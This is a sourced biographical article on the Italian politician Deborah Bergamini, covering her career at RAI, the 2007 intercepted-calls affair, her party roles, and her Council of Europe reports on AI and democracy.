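# Deborah Bergamini: her career in journalism, Italian politics and the Council of Europe, and her work on artificial intelligence

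## Journalism, work for Berlusconi and management at RAI, to 2008

Deborah Bergamini (born 24 October 1967 in Viareggio, Tuscany) is an Italian journalist and politician. She has sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament, since April 2008, and is a deputy secretary of the centre-right party Forza Italia. People who work on AI policy mostly come across her name in papers of the Council of Europe, where she was rapporteur for two reports on AI and democracy. A rapporteur is the member a committee appoints to prepare a report and defend it in debate. Her reports led to resolutions of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly in 2020 and 2026.

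Before she joined the Assembly of the Council of Europe, Bergamini worked as a journalist, on the staff of Silvio Berlusconi and as a manager at RAI, Italy's public broadcaster. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Members of national parliaments make up its Assembly.

### Berlusconi, RAI and Mediaset

Berlusconi (1936–2023) founded Mediaset, the private television group that is RAI's main competitor. In 1994 he also founded Forza Italia, and he led governments while his family still owned the television group. Forza Italia fought the 2008 election on a joint list called the People of Freedom, merged into a party of that name in 2009 and was revived under its original name in 2013. Bergamini entered parliament on the People of Freedom list and now sits for Forza Italia, without having changed sides.

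According to The Independent, RAI ran three of Italy's six terrestrial channels and Mediaset the other three. RAI's president, Claudio Petruccioli, told a parliamentary hearing that channels outside the two groups drew 16 per cent of the daytime audience in 2006, five points more than in 2003 (transcript from the Italian policy foundation Astrid, 2007). RAI and Mediaset therefore shared close to nine-tenths of daytime viewing in 2003, Bergamini's first full year at RAI.

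While Berlusconi was prime minister from 2001 to 2006, opponents accused him of controlling 90 per cent of Italian broadcasting, which he always denied. The figure depends on counting RAI as his, and the case for doing so rested on how RAI fills its posts. *Italian TV in new scandal over political influence* (Reuters, 2007) places RAI at the heart of Italy's spoils system, in which parliament and the government appoint the board by party affiliation and successive governments reward loyal protégés with top jobs. Governments of the left did this too, so political appointments at RAI were not unusual, but Berlusconi's case differed because he also owned RAI's competitor.

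### From Florence to Bloomberg

Bergamini graduated in literature and philosophy from the University of Florence in 1992, according to *Deborah Bergamini*, her jury biography on the Fetisov Journalism Awards site. She then took a postgraduate diploma in American studies at Smith College in Northampton, Massachusetts, specialising in political marketing, the use of market research and advertising methods in politics.

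The OECD notes that Bergamini herself supplied the text of *Deborah Bergamini*, its page about her for a network of parliamentarians. The page is useful mainly for dates and job titles. The fullest account of how she got those jobs is a profile by the journalist Giancarlo Perna, which the news site Blitz Quotidiano reprinted from *Il Giornale*, a daily then linked to the Berlusconi family. Perna wrote it when Berlusconi had just made her his spokesperson. The site's editors introduced it as a syrupy portrait by a usually caustic writer, though parts of it are quite sharp.

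Perna writes that she graduated in languages (English, French and Spanish). This and the other version could both be correct, since Italian universities often taught modern languages within a faculty called Letters and Philosophy.

Bergamini first worked for local newspapers and television stations in Tuscany, and Perna also mentions an apprenticeship at *La Nazione*, the Florence daily. In 1996 she moved to Paris to work for a publisher, Analyses et Synthèses. From 1997 to 1999 she was a reporter in London for Bloomberg's television service.

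There she met Berlusconi. According to Perna, he had come to London to see Margaret Thatcher, and Bergamini interviewed him after the Bloomberg journalist who was due to do so fell ill. Perna places her in Berlusconi's office "a year later, in 1999", which would put the interview in 1998. The colleague's illness and the visit to Thatcher depend on Perna's account, but the standard version of how she entered politics is also that she interviewed Berlusconi for Bloomberg and he then offered her a job.

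### Berlusconi's office and the move to RAI

She was a communications adviser to Berlusconi from 1999 to 2002, first while he led the opposition and then, after he won the 2001 election, at Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's office. Perna calls her duties there ill-defined and says they overlapped with those of Berlusconi's long-serving secretary and his official spokesman, Paolo Bonaiuti, causing growing friction. According to Perna, Berlusconi found her a place at RAI partly to end the friction.

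She joined RAI in 2002 as deputy director of strategic marketing and later became director. Such departments typically study a broadcaster's audiences and competitors and advise on what to show and when. This work is close to scheduling, and Reuters described a RAI executive, almost certainly Bergamini, as "in charge of programming".

Claudio Cappon, RAI's director general in 2007, told a parliamentary committee that the board of directors had decided posts of this importance, so he presumed that their holders had the board's trust; the transcript is in the records of the Camera dei deputati. Perna writes that Berlusconi "placed" her, and that her formal title was in marketing but her real role was as his plenipotentiary at RAI's headquarters. Both accounts can be true, because RAI's board members owed their seats to parties and could vote for a prime minister's choice without breaking any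 rules.

The appointment was contentious for commercial and political reasons. Someone in strategic marketing may know a broadcaster's plans before its competitors do, and Bergamini's previous employer, Berlusconi, had founded RAI's main competitor. He was also head of the government, which had a say in RAI's board. On 18 April 2002, at a press conference with Bulgaria's prime minister, he accused two journalists and a comedian of making "criminal use" of public television, and all three soon disappeared from RAI's screens. Nothing connects Bergamini with that episode, but it made opponents more suspicious of anyone who moved from Berlusconi's staff to RAI that year.

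The harshest account of how she did the job comes from a friendly paper, *Il Giornale*. In it, Perna quotes people who had watched her from inside RAI as saying that she gave a third of her time to her work and two-thirds to lobbying for Berlusconi, with a zeal that did him no good. She quarrelled with the head of external relations, Guido Paglia, who belonged to an allied party, and she telephoned managers at RAI, Mediaset and other stations to explain how to show Berlusconi in a good light. Perna's witnesses are anonymous and the fractions are obviously rough impressions, but the passage carries some weight because *Il Giornale* had little to gain from making her look more partisan than she was.

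Giorgio Lainati, a Forza Italia deputy, defended Bergamini in parliament in December 2007. He said she had worked in RAI's interest for six years and that RAI had constantly beaten its competitors over the previous five. He denied that anyone there had been working for the competition. Good ratings count in favour of a marketing director, but they don't show whether she also did favours for Mediaset on particular evenings, as she was accused of doing by then.

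### The intercepted calls and her departure

On 21 November 2007 the left-leaning daily *la Repubblica* printed transcripts of phone calls between RAI and Mediaset executives from 2004 and 2005. The most damaging calls took place in April 2005, on the day results came in from regional elections that Berlusconi's coalition had lost badly. According to Reuters, a former Berlusconi assistant who had become a RAI executive advised her counterpart at Mediaset to air "a strong prime-time programme" that night to draw viewers away from RAI's talk show on the results. In another call that day, a top male RAI manager said that he had spoken to Berlusconi's spokesman and was pushing to delay RAI's announcement of the results.

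Reuters did not name the woman. The description fits Bergamini, and Cappon later told parliament that, as far as RAI knew, investigators had tapped only her line.

The allegation was that managers of two competing broadcasters had worked together to soften the news of a prime minister's defeat. *La Repubblica*'s editor, Ezio Mauro, called the supposed network the "Delta structure". Mediaset announced that it would sue the paper, and one of its board members called the allegations "nonsense". Renato Schifani, a senator from Berlusconi's party, saw the allegations as an attempt to rush through a media bill that the centre right regarded as an attack on Mediaset. By then Romano Prodi's centre-left government was in office, and RAI's management had moved closer to it.

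Parliament's oversight committee for RAI discussed the matter the next day, at a session called to hear RAI's director of TV production (Commissione di vigilanza RAI, *Audizione del Direttore Produzione TV della RAI, Andrea Lorusso Caputi*, 2007). The chairman read out a letter from Cappon, who had so far seen only press reports. Cappon had ordered an internal inquiry and told RAI's lawyers to register the company as an injured party. Members of the governing majority wanted an immediate public debate, but Lainati objected that they wanted a trial with no judge and no defence.

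By 18 December RAI had suspended Bergamini. Cappon gave his reasons that day, in the Commissione di vigilanza RAI's *Audizione del direttore generale della RAI*:

- The taps came from a Milan criminal investigation into the bankruptcy of a company called HDC. Because they covered only her telephone, the conduct open to question was mostly hers, and the affair had badly damaged RAI's image.
- She had declined to answer questions from RAI's ethics-code committee and then from its internal auditors, citing the way the calls had reached the newspapers. Nobody else whom RAI had approached had refused. Clemente Mimun, who no longer worked there, had even rung up and asked to be questioned.
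- The communications regulator had opened an inquiry, and the competition authority had asked the Milan prosecutors for documents.

Cappon was answering Senator Massimo Baldini of Forza Italia, who had objected that the suspension was in effect a punishment and that RAI had suspended only one employee although the calls involved several. Baldini had also complained that *Annozero*, a RAI current affairs programme, had focused on Bergamini while the inquiry was still open. Cappon insisted that the suspension was precautionary, not disciplinary. It released her from work during the inquiry, and he had not replaced her. He said that *Annozero* had used facts already reported in every newspaper.

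Marco Beltrandi, a member of a small party in the majority, asked how RAI would find out whether the plans in the calls had been carried out or only discussed. He pointed out that the Milan case could not answer this because it concerned a bankruptcy. Cappon said the auditors were comparing summaries of the calls with the schedule and with what RAI had broadcast, and were questioning Nexus, a polling firm involved in the election coverage. The auditors also wanted to know whether ordinary caution explained why the national summary of the results had gone out at 10.30 in the evening. Prosecutors had judged the calls irrelevant to the bankruptcy and were considering whether the calls pointed to some other offence. At this stage, neither RAI nor a court had found that the conversations had changed anything on screen.

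Bergamini disputed part of Cappon's account. The Commissione di vigilanza RAI's *Audizione del direttore generale della RAI* (2008), the transcript of the 17 January session, contains the chairman's summary of a letter from her. She wrote that she had never said she would not cooperate with the company and had only asked to postpone her appearance before the ethics-code committee so that she could study the complaints against her more fully. The summary includes nothing from her about the calls themselves. The session ran out of time, and the chairman postponed the rest of the hearing to 22 January.

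She left RAI that same month. Fetisov Journalism Awards gives January 2008 as the end of her employment but does not say why she left. Perna writes that she was eventually forced to resign, but that RAI's internal inquiry ended without result and the magistrates closed their file. His account of the resignation is fairly persuasive because it is awkward for her and fits the timing, since she left two months after the transcripts appeared. His account of the inquiries deserves more caution because he was writing years later, in a newspaper that sided with Berlusconi in the quarrel, and he dismissed Mauro's campaign as the usual dust cloud. He also does not say how the two regulators' work ended.

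In April 2008 she won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies on Berlusconi's list. Perna wrote that this eased the shock of losing her job. The left-wing daily L'Unità (2011) wrote that she had been "repaid" with the seat for leaving RAI. Writers from opposite political camps both saw the seat as compensation, though neither offers evidence of a bargain.

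## Deputy and party official in Rome, since 2008

Bergamini entered the Chamber of Deputies on 29 April 2008 as a deputy for Tuscany, elected on the People of Freedom list. Under the electoral law of the time, voters could choose a list but not a candidate on it. Seats went to candidates in the order the party had ranked them, so a deputy who wanted to be re-elected had to stay on good terms with whoever drew up the list. The same issue led to a dispute in her party in 2026.

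### Four elections

By 2010 she had fallen out with Denis Verdini, one of Berlusconi's most powerful organisers, and Massimo Parisi, the regional coordinator, who together ran the party in Tuscany. She and four other People of Freedom members of parliament went to see Berlusconi at Palazzo Grazioli, his Rome residence, to warn him about the state of the Tuscan party.

She repeated the complaint in an interview with *Corriere della Sera*, which Blitz Quotidiano summarised. She said that the party had lost 245,000 votes in a year, that its regional leadership never met, and that critics were threatened with losing their place on the next list. "It's like being in a Soviet, purges included," she said. She thought this was driving founding members of Forza Italia towards Gianfranco Fini, a former ally of Berlusconi who had set up a rival party. She denied ever attacking Verdini personally, and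 said she objected to the "totalitarian" way others ran the Tuscan party in his name.

At the next election, in February 2013, she won her seat in neighbouring Emilia-Romagna. Parisi won one in Tuscany, according to the official results published by the Camera dei deputati (2015). The People of Freedom was weak in Emilia-Romagna, where it took 16 per cent of the vote, compared with almost 22 per cent nationally. Blitz Quotidiano listed only five of its candidates among the region's 45 new deputies. The party had ranked Bergamini high enough to be one of them, so her move doesn't really look like a punishment.

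Berlusconi's coalition had few safe places to offer candidates that year. It finished only about 126,000 votes behind the centre left, out of 34 million, but the law gave the winner a large bonus of seats. The centre left got 340 seats and Berlusconi's side got 124, compared with the 190 his side would have won under a purely proportional count.

By 2018 a new law had brought back single-member seats for a little over a third of the Chamber. Bergamini won one of them for the centre-right coalition in Massa, up the coast from her native Viareggio. She probably owed the seat largely to her allies. With about three-quarters of polling stations counted, Blitz Quotidiano (2018) put Forza Italia at around 10 per cent in Tuscany, down from 17 or 18 per cent in 2013, while its ally the League had risen from under 1 per cent to 17. The centre right was ahead in seven of the region's single-member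 seats, including Massa, although the centre left had more votes across Tuscany.

She kept a Tuscan seat in 2022, when a constitutional reform cut the Chamber from 630 members to 400, and is now in her fourth term.

### Work in the Chamber

Her committee work followed on from her years in television. From 2008 she sat on the committee on transport, posts and telecommunications, which shares responsibility for broadcasting with the culture committee. She also became vice-chair of a commission of inquiry into piracy and counterfeiting. Italian commissions of inquiry have the same investigative powers as magistrates and can summon witnesses. In her biography for the OECD she dates the vice-chair post to 2008–2011, but another published biography puts her election to it in November 2011. She may have given the years she worked on the subject rather than the years she held the office.

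The same OECD text describes her as vice-chair of the transport committee. The text is undated but calls her a member of Forza Italia, so she must have supplied it after the party's revival in November 2013. She has probably left the post since. The programme of a party conference in Milan on 9 October 2026, in Radio Radicale's *L'ottimismo della volontà*, lists another Forza Italia deputy, Andrea Caroppo, as a vice-chair. Committees of the Chamber have two vice-chairs, and one normally comes from the opposition, so Forza Italia is unlikely to hold both posts. She would not have been vice-chair while she was in government in 2021 and 2022, so the possible periods are late 2013 to early 2021 and late 2022 to some point before October 2026.

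In 2011 she voted against some of the last measures of Berlusconi's government. Giancarlo Perna, in the profile that Blitz Quotidiano reprinted, attributes these votes to her closeness to Antonio Martino, a free-market economist and former minister who opposed the economic policy of the finance minister, Giulio Tremonti. Because of the votes, some expected her to join the dissidents then gathering around Angelino Alfano, Berlusconi's deputy in the party. Perna thought she was too attached to Berlusconi to leave him. He also doubted that she was a real free-marketeer, because she supported quotas for women.

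Perna wrote that she had spent her first years in the Chamber "without infamy and without praise". By then she had been out of the public eye for several years. He mentioned no law or campaign of hers on the media.

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, began as a bill from Giorgia Meloni's government. Forza Italia, a partner in that government, supported the bill. Bergamini has argued for her views on AI mainly in Strasbourg, as a member of the Council of Europe's Assembly.

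### Undersecretary under Draghi

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, formed a government in February 2021 that included almost every large party but not Meloni's Brothers of Italy. Bergamini became undersecretary for relations with parliament in the prime minister's office, where she had worked for Berlusconi 20 years earlier. She held the post from 2021 to 2022, according to the OpenSanctions database.

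An Italian undersecretary belongs to the government but has no vote in cabinet. Undersecretaries assist a minister and often stand in for one, for example by answering deputies' questions or giving the government's opinion on amendments in committee. An undersecretary responsible for relations with parliament also helps to settle the timetable with party group leaders and to find out in advance which bills are in trouble. Under Draghi, Bergamini had to do this with a majority whose members had spent years campaigning against each other. The job was mainly negotiation and gave her little chance to make policy of her own.

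The government fell in July 2022, after Forza Italia, the League and the Five Star Movement refused to support it in a vote of confidence. All three of Forza Italia's ministers left the party over this, but Bergamini stayed and joined its group in the new Chamber in October. Forza Italia has since regained her old brief, which Paolo Barelli held in October 2026, according to Radio Radicale.

### From spokesperson to deputy secretary

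Her first prominent party job was as spokesperson. Perna gives her age as 46 and mentions the New Centre-Right, which Alfano founded when he broke with Berlusconi in November 2013, so she was appointed between November 2013 and October 2014.

According to Perna, Berlusconi had meant to freeze all appointments indefinitely but made an exception to keep Bergamini, who was unhappy with her position in Forza Italia and apparently thinking of joining Alfano. The job lay outside the party's formal structure, which made it look like a personal favour. Perna puts this down partly to gallantry, claiming that Berlusconi minded losing a woman from the party far more than losing a man. A simpler explanation is that Berlusconi had just lost many of his parliamentarians to Alfano and that Bergamini, as even Perna concedes, had the right qualifications for the job.

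Berlusconi died in June 2023, and Antonio Tajani, the foreign minister, took over as party leader. In February 2024 a party congress confirmed Tajani as secretary and chose four deputy secretaries: Bergamini; Roberto Occhiuto, the president of Calabria; Alberto Cirio, the president of Piedmont; and Stefano Benigni, a member of the Chamber of Deputies close to Tajani. Bergamini's position no longer depended on a personal appointment by Berlusconi, but his family still mattered a great deal in the party. It kept his name in its full title, and his heirs had taken over his guarantees for its debts.

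### The dispute over Forza Italia's direction

The next general election is due in 2027, and by June 2026 the party was already arguing about candidates. Lorenzo Costantino (2026) reported in *Forza Italia, Marina Berlusconi prepara il ricambio per le elezioni 2027* that Marina Berlusconi, Silvio's eldest child, wanted a say in the lists. She favoured younger people and managers, including some from Mediaset and other family companies. Some in the party wanted her to intervene more firmly, while others complained that the family already had too much influence. Bergamini's background in media management is close to the profile Marina Berlusconi was said to want, but a search for new faces may not favour a deputy in her fourth term.

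On 11 July the daily *Il Foglio* presented Bergamini and Occhiuto as a counterweight to Tajani. Luca Roberto's article, *Dentro FI s'avanza l'asse Bergamini-Occhiuto (per dare voce a Marina B.)* (2026), described an "axis" between the two that gave more weight to the family's wishes. Benigni was firmly on Tajani's side and handling much of his negotiation over a new electoral law. Cirio was supposed to mediate between Tajani and the family, but party insiders thought he was increasingly giving way to Tajani.

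Occhiuto's part in this was mostly economic. He had been pressing for liberalisation, had met Uber executives, and had discussed growth and productivity with business groups in Milan. He had also discussed these subjects with Marina Berlusconi more than once over lunch there. For Bergamini's part, Roberto relies on two positions she had taken.

One was her opposition to preference votes, which would let voters pick individual candidates on a party's list. Tajani was officially against them too, but people in the party whispered that they might benefit him by helping his supporters get elected. Bergamini campaigned against them in earnest. That week she and a party colleague, Isabella De Monte, signed a letter in which Chiara Gribaudo, of the opposition Democratic Party, argued that preference votes would work against the alternation of men and women. Bergamini had also said several times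 that preference votes were no "panacea" for the problems of representation.

Keeping preference votes out would leave more power with whoever draws up the lists, and Marina Berlusconi wanted influence over the lists. It would also preserve the power that Bergamini had accused the Tuscan leadership of abusing in 2010. But Bergamini could hold this view without speaking for the family. Perna had noted her support for quotas more than ten years earlier, when Marina Berlusconi's plans for the lists were not an issue, and a letter about women's chances of election is consistent with that support.

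The other position concerned end-of-life law, on which Roberto counts her among the most liberal people in Forza Italia and close to Marina Berlusconi. In May Bergamini had welcomed the subject's return to parliament as a sign that politicians were at last taking responsibility for it, and she hoped for a debate before the next election. She spoke of the dignity of the person and of the relation between rights and the protection of life. She credited Forza Italia with a "decisive role" in reopening the discussion and gave no hint of a disagreement with its leader.

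People in the party denied that Bergamini and Occhiuto had formed a faction. "We're not like the PD," they told Roberto, referring to the Democratic Party, which is known for its organised factions. Roberto partly agreed. He saw no plot to overturn the leadership, and thought the two were very different people, Bergamini calm and reflective and Occhiuto more impulsive. But he thought both believed that Tajani's inner circle did not always represent a line that deserved more weight.

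The evidence for the axis is stronger for Occhiuto than for Bergamini. Roberto reports conversations between Occhiuto and Marina Berlusconi, but says of Bergamini only that her opinions match the family's and that Silvio Berlusconi had always thought highly of her. Her statements and her signature on the letter are public, but much of the interpretation comes from unnamed people in a party that was already quarrelling. She seems to have been a useful ally for the family that summer, but it is much less clear whether she was acting on its behalf. The argument continued into late August, when Zazoom's *Occhiuto Bergamini Craxi e… Berlusconi* (2026), a summary of an article from the magazine *Formiche*, reported growing tension between those who wanted to keep things as they were and those with larger ambitions.

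She sounds much like the rest of the governing coalition on migration and the left. Francesco Curridori interviewed her on 5 October 2026 for il Giornale's *La sinistra insegue dei modelli pericolosi*, and asked whether it was a mistake to treat the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as models. She replied that the Italian left made a totem of anyone who opposed Meloni. She said that Spain and France were both politically unstable, and that Sánchez was sinking under allegations of corruption, a reversal on housing policy and what she called the "surrender" of Ceuta, the Spanish city on the North African coast.

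She said that under a left-wing government Italy would have "many little Ceutas", where irregular migrants laid down the law and local people lived in fear. She called integration a means to civil coexistence but wanted it to come with strict rules. Curridori also asked whether an alliance between the radical left and Muslim immigrants could lead to riots in Italy. Bergamini answered that pro-Palestinian demonstrations had already shown something of the kind, united by antisemitism and hostility to the West. She accused the centre-left opposition of being too indulgent towards left-wing extremism and Islamic fundamentalism.

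The interviewer asked leading questions and she offered no figures, so the interview is better evidence of how she campaigns than of what she would do about migration. Its tone is also very different from that of her remarks on end-of-life law, or of the letter she had signed with a Democrat three months before.

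## The Parliamentary Assembly and how she became rapporteur on AI

Each national parliament chooses some of its members to sit in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), and they continue to serve as deputies or senators at home. Italy has 18 representatives and 18 substitutes, who can take an absent representative's place and vote. The Assembly's ordinary session lasts at most 31 days a year, spread over several weeks in Strasbourg.

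PACE's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (1999), which the Assembly has amended many times, most recently in 2025, set the conditions for national delegations. A delegation should reflect the balance of parties in its parliament, and one of Italy's size must include at least 12 women. The Assembly ratifies the names, and the mandates run until the next session opens in January. After a general election, a parliament has six months to name a new delegation, and the old one can stay on in the meantime.

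### Three periods in Strasbourg

Bergamini joined the Assembly on 29 September 2008, five months after she entered the Chamber, according to her official PACE profile, *Ms Deborah BERGAMINI*. Her first period lasted until 3 September 2018. Italy had held an election on 4 March that year, and the six months for which the old delegation could stay on had just ended. She returned on 8 October, when the Assembly next met. Her second period ended on 25 March 2021, and her third began on 23 January 2023.

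The profile doesn't explain the 22-month gap between 2021 and 2023, but the reason was almost certainly her post in Mario Draghi's government. She left the Assembly within weeks of becoming an undersecretary and returned at the first session to open after that government had left office. She could in principle have kept her seat, because she remained a deputy throughout and the Council of Europe's statute bars only members of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments. But sitting in an assembly that questions governments would have been awkward while she served in one.

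### Media, the Lisbon centre and the party group

Her first committee in Strasbourg dealt with culture, science and education, and from 2012 also with the media. From March 2012 to January 2014 she chaired its sub-committee on media and the information society, a term that covered the internet and digital communications. She had left RAI only four years earlier, after the intercepted calls. A sub-committee prepares work for its parent committee, which has to approve its decisions, so she learned more about the subject as chair than she could decide. She served two terms, the most the current rules normally allow.

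From March 2009 to June 2013 she also chaired the North-South Centre in Lisbon, according to the Fetisov Journalism Awards. The centre, formally the European Centre for Global Interdependence and Solidarity, is a Council of Europe body that promotes dialogue between Europe and its southern neighbours, largely through education and youth work. The post has no obvious connection with AI, but it fits with her later seat on the Assembly's sub-committee on the Middle East and the Arab world.

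In November 2013 the Italian delegation gave her a full seat on the Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy, which later produced both of her AI reports. On 27 January 2014, the day after her last term as sub-committee chair ended, she became a vice-chair of the EPP/CD, the centre-right group that includes Forza Italia's members. She held that post until February 2018 and has held it again since January 2023, with a period as an ordinary member of the group in between. Fetisov Journalism Awards also lists her, without dates, as a vice-president of the Italian delegation.

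Her work in the third period has been broader. In June 2023 she joined the Monitoring Committee, which checks whether member states meet their obligations to the Council, and she is one of its rapporteurs on Slovakia. She has also spoken in the Assembly about migrants arriving in Italy and repression in Iran. On 26 January 2026 she became second vice-chair of the political affairs committee, and that April she spoke for it in the debate on another member's report. Her second AI report was already well under way when she became vice-chair, so the post cannot have helped her get it.

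### How the Assembly makes a report

The same procedure applies to AI as to any other subject:

1. Members table a motion for a resolution, a text of up to 300 words asking the Assembly to take up a subject. It needs 20 signatures from at least five national delegations. A committee can also adopt a motion of its own, provided the subject is within its remit.
2. The Bureau, which runs the Assembly's business, can drop the motion, send it to a committee for information or refer it to one for a report. Other committees may give opinions. The Assembly, or its smaller Standing Committee, ratifies the decision. The reference lapses after two years.
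3. The committee appoints a rapporteur.
4. The rapporteur proposes a timetable, gathers evidence and writes a draft. The committee can hold hearings with outside experts, and the rapporteur should normally publish a list of the people consulted.
5. The committee votes on the draft resolution and on any recommendation to the Committee of Ministers. It only takes note of the explanatory memorandum, which contains the rapporteur's own reasoning. Members who disagree can have their views printed with the report.
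6. The Assembly debates the report, votes on amendments and then votes on the whole text. The Standing Committee can do this on its behalf between sessions. The rapporteur stays in charge of the follow-up for a year.

For the third step, the rules list criteria for committees in order of priority: competence and availability, fair representation of the political groups, balance between women and men, and geographical and national balance. At least a third of a committee's rapporteurs must be women, and nobody already preparing five reports or opinions can take on another. A draft revision of the rules, PACE's *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure*, keeps the criteria in the same order but lowers the general limit to three reports.

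Committees share reports among the groups by the d'Hondt system, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament. It divides each group's membership by one, two, three and so on, and gives the next report to the group with the highest figure not yet used. If three groups had 200, 150 and 60 members, the largest group would get three of the first six reports, the middle group two, and the smallest group one.

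Competence is officially the most important criterion, but it is the hardest to measure because most experienced politicians can make some claim to it. A committee can calculate which group is due a report, so in practice a group's turn may well narrow the field before anyone compares the candidates' knowledge.

When the committee makes the appointment, candidates must also declare any interest connected with the subject, and the minutes record what they declare. Rapporteurs undertake not to accept instructions from governments, organisations or pressure groups. If a rapporteur has hidden a relevant interest, the committee must replace them.

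### The committee's own motion in 2019

The first AI report began with a motion that the political affairs committee tabled on 10 April 2019 (Doc. 14868). In PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019), the committee warned that AI was already affecting elections through personalised political targeting and misinformation on social media. It also worried about the power of a few private companies and about governments using AI to watch and censor their citizens. It wanted the Assembly to have an early say in any new treaty.

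The motion asked for proposals from "all concerned committees", so Bergamini's report was one of several. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention* counted five that the Standing Committee adopted together in October 2020. The others covered work, health, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. Hers, on democracy, was the most general, but she had been chosen to write one committee's contribution, not to be the Assembly's specialist on AI.

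The committee tabled the motion as a body, so the text carries no signatures. Bergamini had been a full member again since November 2018 and could have suggested the subject or helped draft the motion, but the document does not show whether she did.

The motion was referred to the committee on 12 April, two days after it was tabled, according to the opening page of *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2020). At a meeting of the OECD's parliamentary network in Paris in October 2019, Bergamini (2019) said that the committee had appointed her rapporteur "last April". The committee later issued the speech as one of its own documents, so she is unlikely to have mistaken the month. The committee therefore named a rapporteur less than three weeks after tabling the motion. It may already have had her in mind when it tabled the motion, but it could have moved as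 quickly without a candidate if it considered the subject urgent.

She did not say in the speech why the committee had chosen her, and no published source gives the reason. None of the offices she had held in the Assembly dealt specifically with AI, and in April 2019 she was neither a vice-chair of her group nor an officer of the committee. Her background suited the motion, which was largely about influencing voters. She had studied political marketing, advised Berlusconi on communications, worked in strategic marketing at RAI and chaired the media sub-committee. If the committee used the present criteria, her membership of the EPP/CD and the need for women rapporteurs could also have counted, though other members of the 81-seat committee could have met both criteria.

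Her move from Strasbourg to the government interrupted the follow-up five months after the Standing Committee adopted the report. A rapporteur would normally have stayed in charge of it for another seven months.

### The 2024 motion and her second appointment

The second report began with a motion that Bergamini did not sign. George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece who sits with the Socialists, tabled the motion, Doc. 15978, on 18 April 2024 with 22 other signatories. Thirteen of the 23 were Socialists, five were liberals and three belonged to Bergamini's group. The two Italians who signed, Valentina Grippo and Andrea Orlando, were both from parties in opposition to Bergamini's.

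In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, Papandreou, Ævarsdóttir and colleagues (2024) followed up the Assembly's opinion on the draft Framework Convention on AI, the Council of Europe's treaty on the subject. They asked the Assembly to study how AI threatens democracy and human rights, including elections and the courts. They also raised the much narrower question of whether AI helps authoritarian governments misuse laws against money laundering and terrorist financing to pursue critics abroad.

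Their motion named one possible remedy, the blockchain behind the digital currency Bitcoin. A blockchain is a shared record stored on many computers, which makes it very hard to change an entry without anyone noticing. Papandreou and colleagues thought it could authenticate information and protect election results, and gave Guatemala's 2023 presidential election as an example. This could work for something like a polling station's tally, because anyone could check that the published copy matched the one first recorded. It is much less useful against false content in general, because a blockchain can show that a video has not changed since someone registered it, but not that the video was genuine.

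The motion did not commit the rapporteur to this idea. The draft resolution in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026) does not mention Bitcoin, blockchain or the laws on money laundering. Bergamini kept the motion's title and general subject but dropped its most unusual proposals.

The reference to the political affairs committee dates from 24 June 2024. The committee held its first hearing for the report on 5 March 2025, so it probably appointed Bergamini in those eight months. She lists the hearings in her introduction to the report and mentions that she was also rapporteur in 2020, but she doesn't say when or why she was appointed again. Any reason the committee recorded would be in its minutes, which go to its members but not to the public. The report came out on 2 June 2026, about three weeks before the reference would have lapsed.

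The report was requested mostly by Socialists but went to a centre-right member who had not signed the motion. Signing a motion does not entitle anyone to write the report, and under the rule on fair shares between groups it can easily go to another group. Papandreou may not have wanted the job, or the EPP/CD may have been next in line.

Bergamini was much better qualified than in 2019 because she had already written a report for the same committee on almost the same subject. Few other members had that experience, and it is the most likely explanation for her second appointment. Her position as a vice-chair of the EPP/CD may also have helped, since a group's leaders are well placed to influence which of its members put themselves forward. There is no record of how either factor affected the committee's choice.

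In her public 2026 *Declaration of interests*, Bergamini wrote that she had no interests relevant to the AI report and therefore no conflicts to manage. She listed an unpaid seat in 2025 on the advisory board of the Bloomberg Leaders Circle, which connects her with Bloomberg, where she worked in the 1990s. The company sells news and financial data and uses AI in its products, so she might have explained why she thought the seat irrelevant. Still, an unpaid advisory role is weak grounds for suspecting a conflict in a report about democracy.

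The form covers jobs and offices from only the current year and the two before it, so it leaves out her time at RAI. It also has no section on a party's financial backers. Forza Italia depends on guarantees from the Berlusconi family, whose television group competes for advertising with the online platforms that Bergamini's report proposes to regulate. Readers would not learn of this connection from her declaration, though the connection doesn't show that the family influenced the report.

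## What she argued about AI, 2019 to 2026

Bergamini gave an early account of her views on AI in her October 2019 speech to the OECD's parliamentary network in Paris. She began with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that liberal democracy is more fragile than people believe, then raised two worries that recur in both of her reports.

One of Bergamini's arguments was that people were handing their decisions over to algorithms. She mentioned Google Maps, and driverless cars that would have to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian. She asked who chose a machine's goals, and what became of her own responsibility if the machine decided. She said AI could already pick investments or predict whether someone would commit a crime, and perhaps could even decide whom she would vote for. These examples differ in how much choice people have, since a driver can ignore a suggested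 route but someone whom an algorithm marks as a likely criminal can't ignore the police.

She also worried about the companies, which were often limited only by "self-regulatory codes, which they have in actual fact written themselves". She asked whether that was right, and whether private algorithms should carry out public functions at all. She had no answers yet and wanted international bodies such as the Council of Europe to work on them, saying "we are already late".

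In April 2020 she said that AI could help to detect and contain outbreaks but was no "silver bullet", according to Agence Europe's *COVID-19, PACE rapporteur calls for reduction of artificial intelligence surveillance* (2020). She wanted governments to use these tools only for limited purposes and periods, and to scale back any new monitoring powers once the pandemic ended.

She spoke about the technology companies again on 28 January 2021, three weeks after Twitter closed Donald Trump's account. She told PACE that the closure had highlighted the "public function" of the digital giants. She said she was not defending Trump's use of social networks, and that the underlying problem was the lack of democratic governance of the internet. Many European politicians who disliked Trump said much the same that month, including Angela Merkel, then German chancellor.

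### The 2020 report and the Framework Convention

The Assembly's Standing Committee adopted her first report (Doc. 15150) on 22 October 2020, as Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181. These are the Assembly's texts, not personal statements, but the resolution includes a phrase she had used at a committee hearing a year earlier. PACE's *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019) records her warning there of "digital authoritarianism - a new social order competing with democracy". The Assembly's staff help rapporteurs with drafting, so she may not have coined the phrase.

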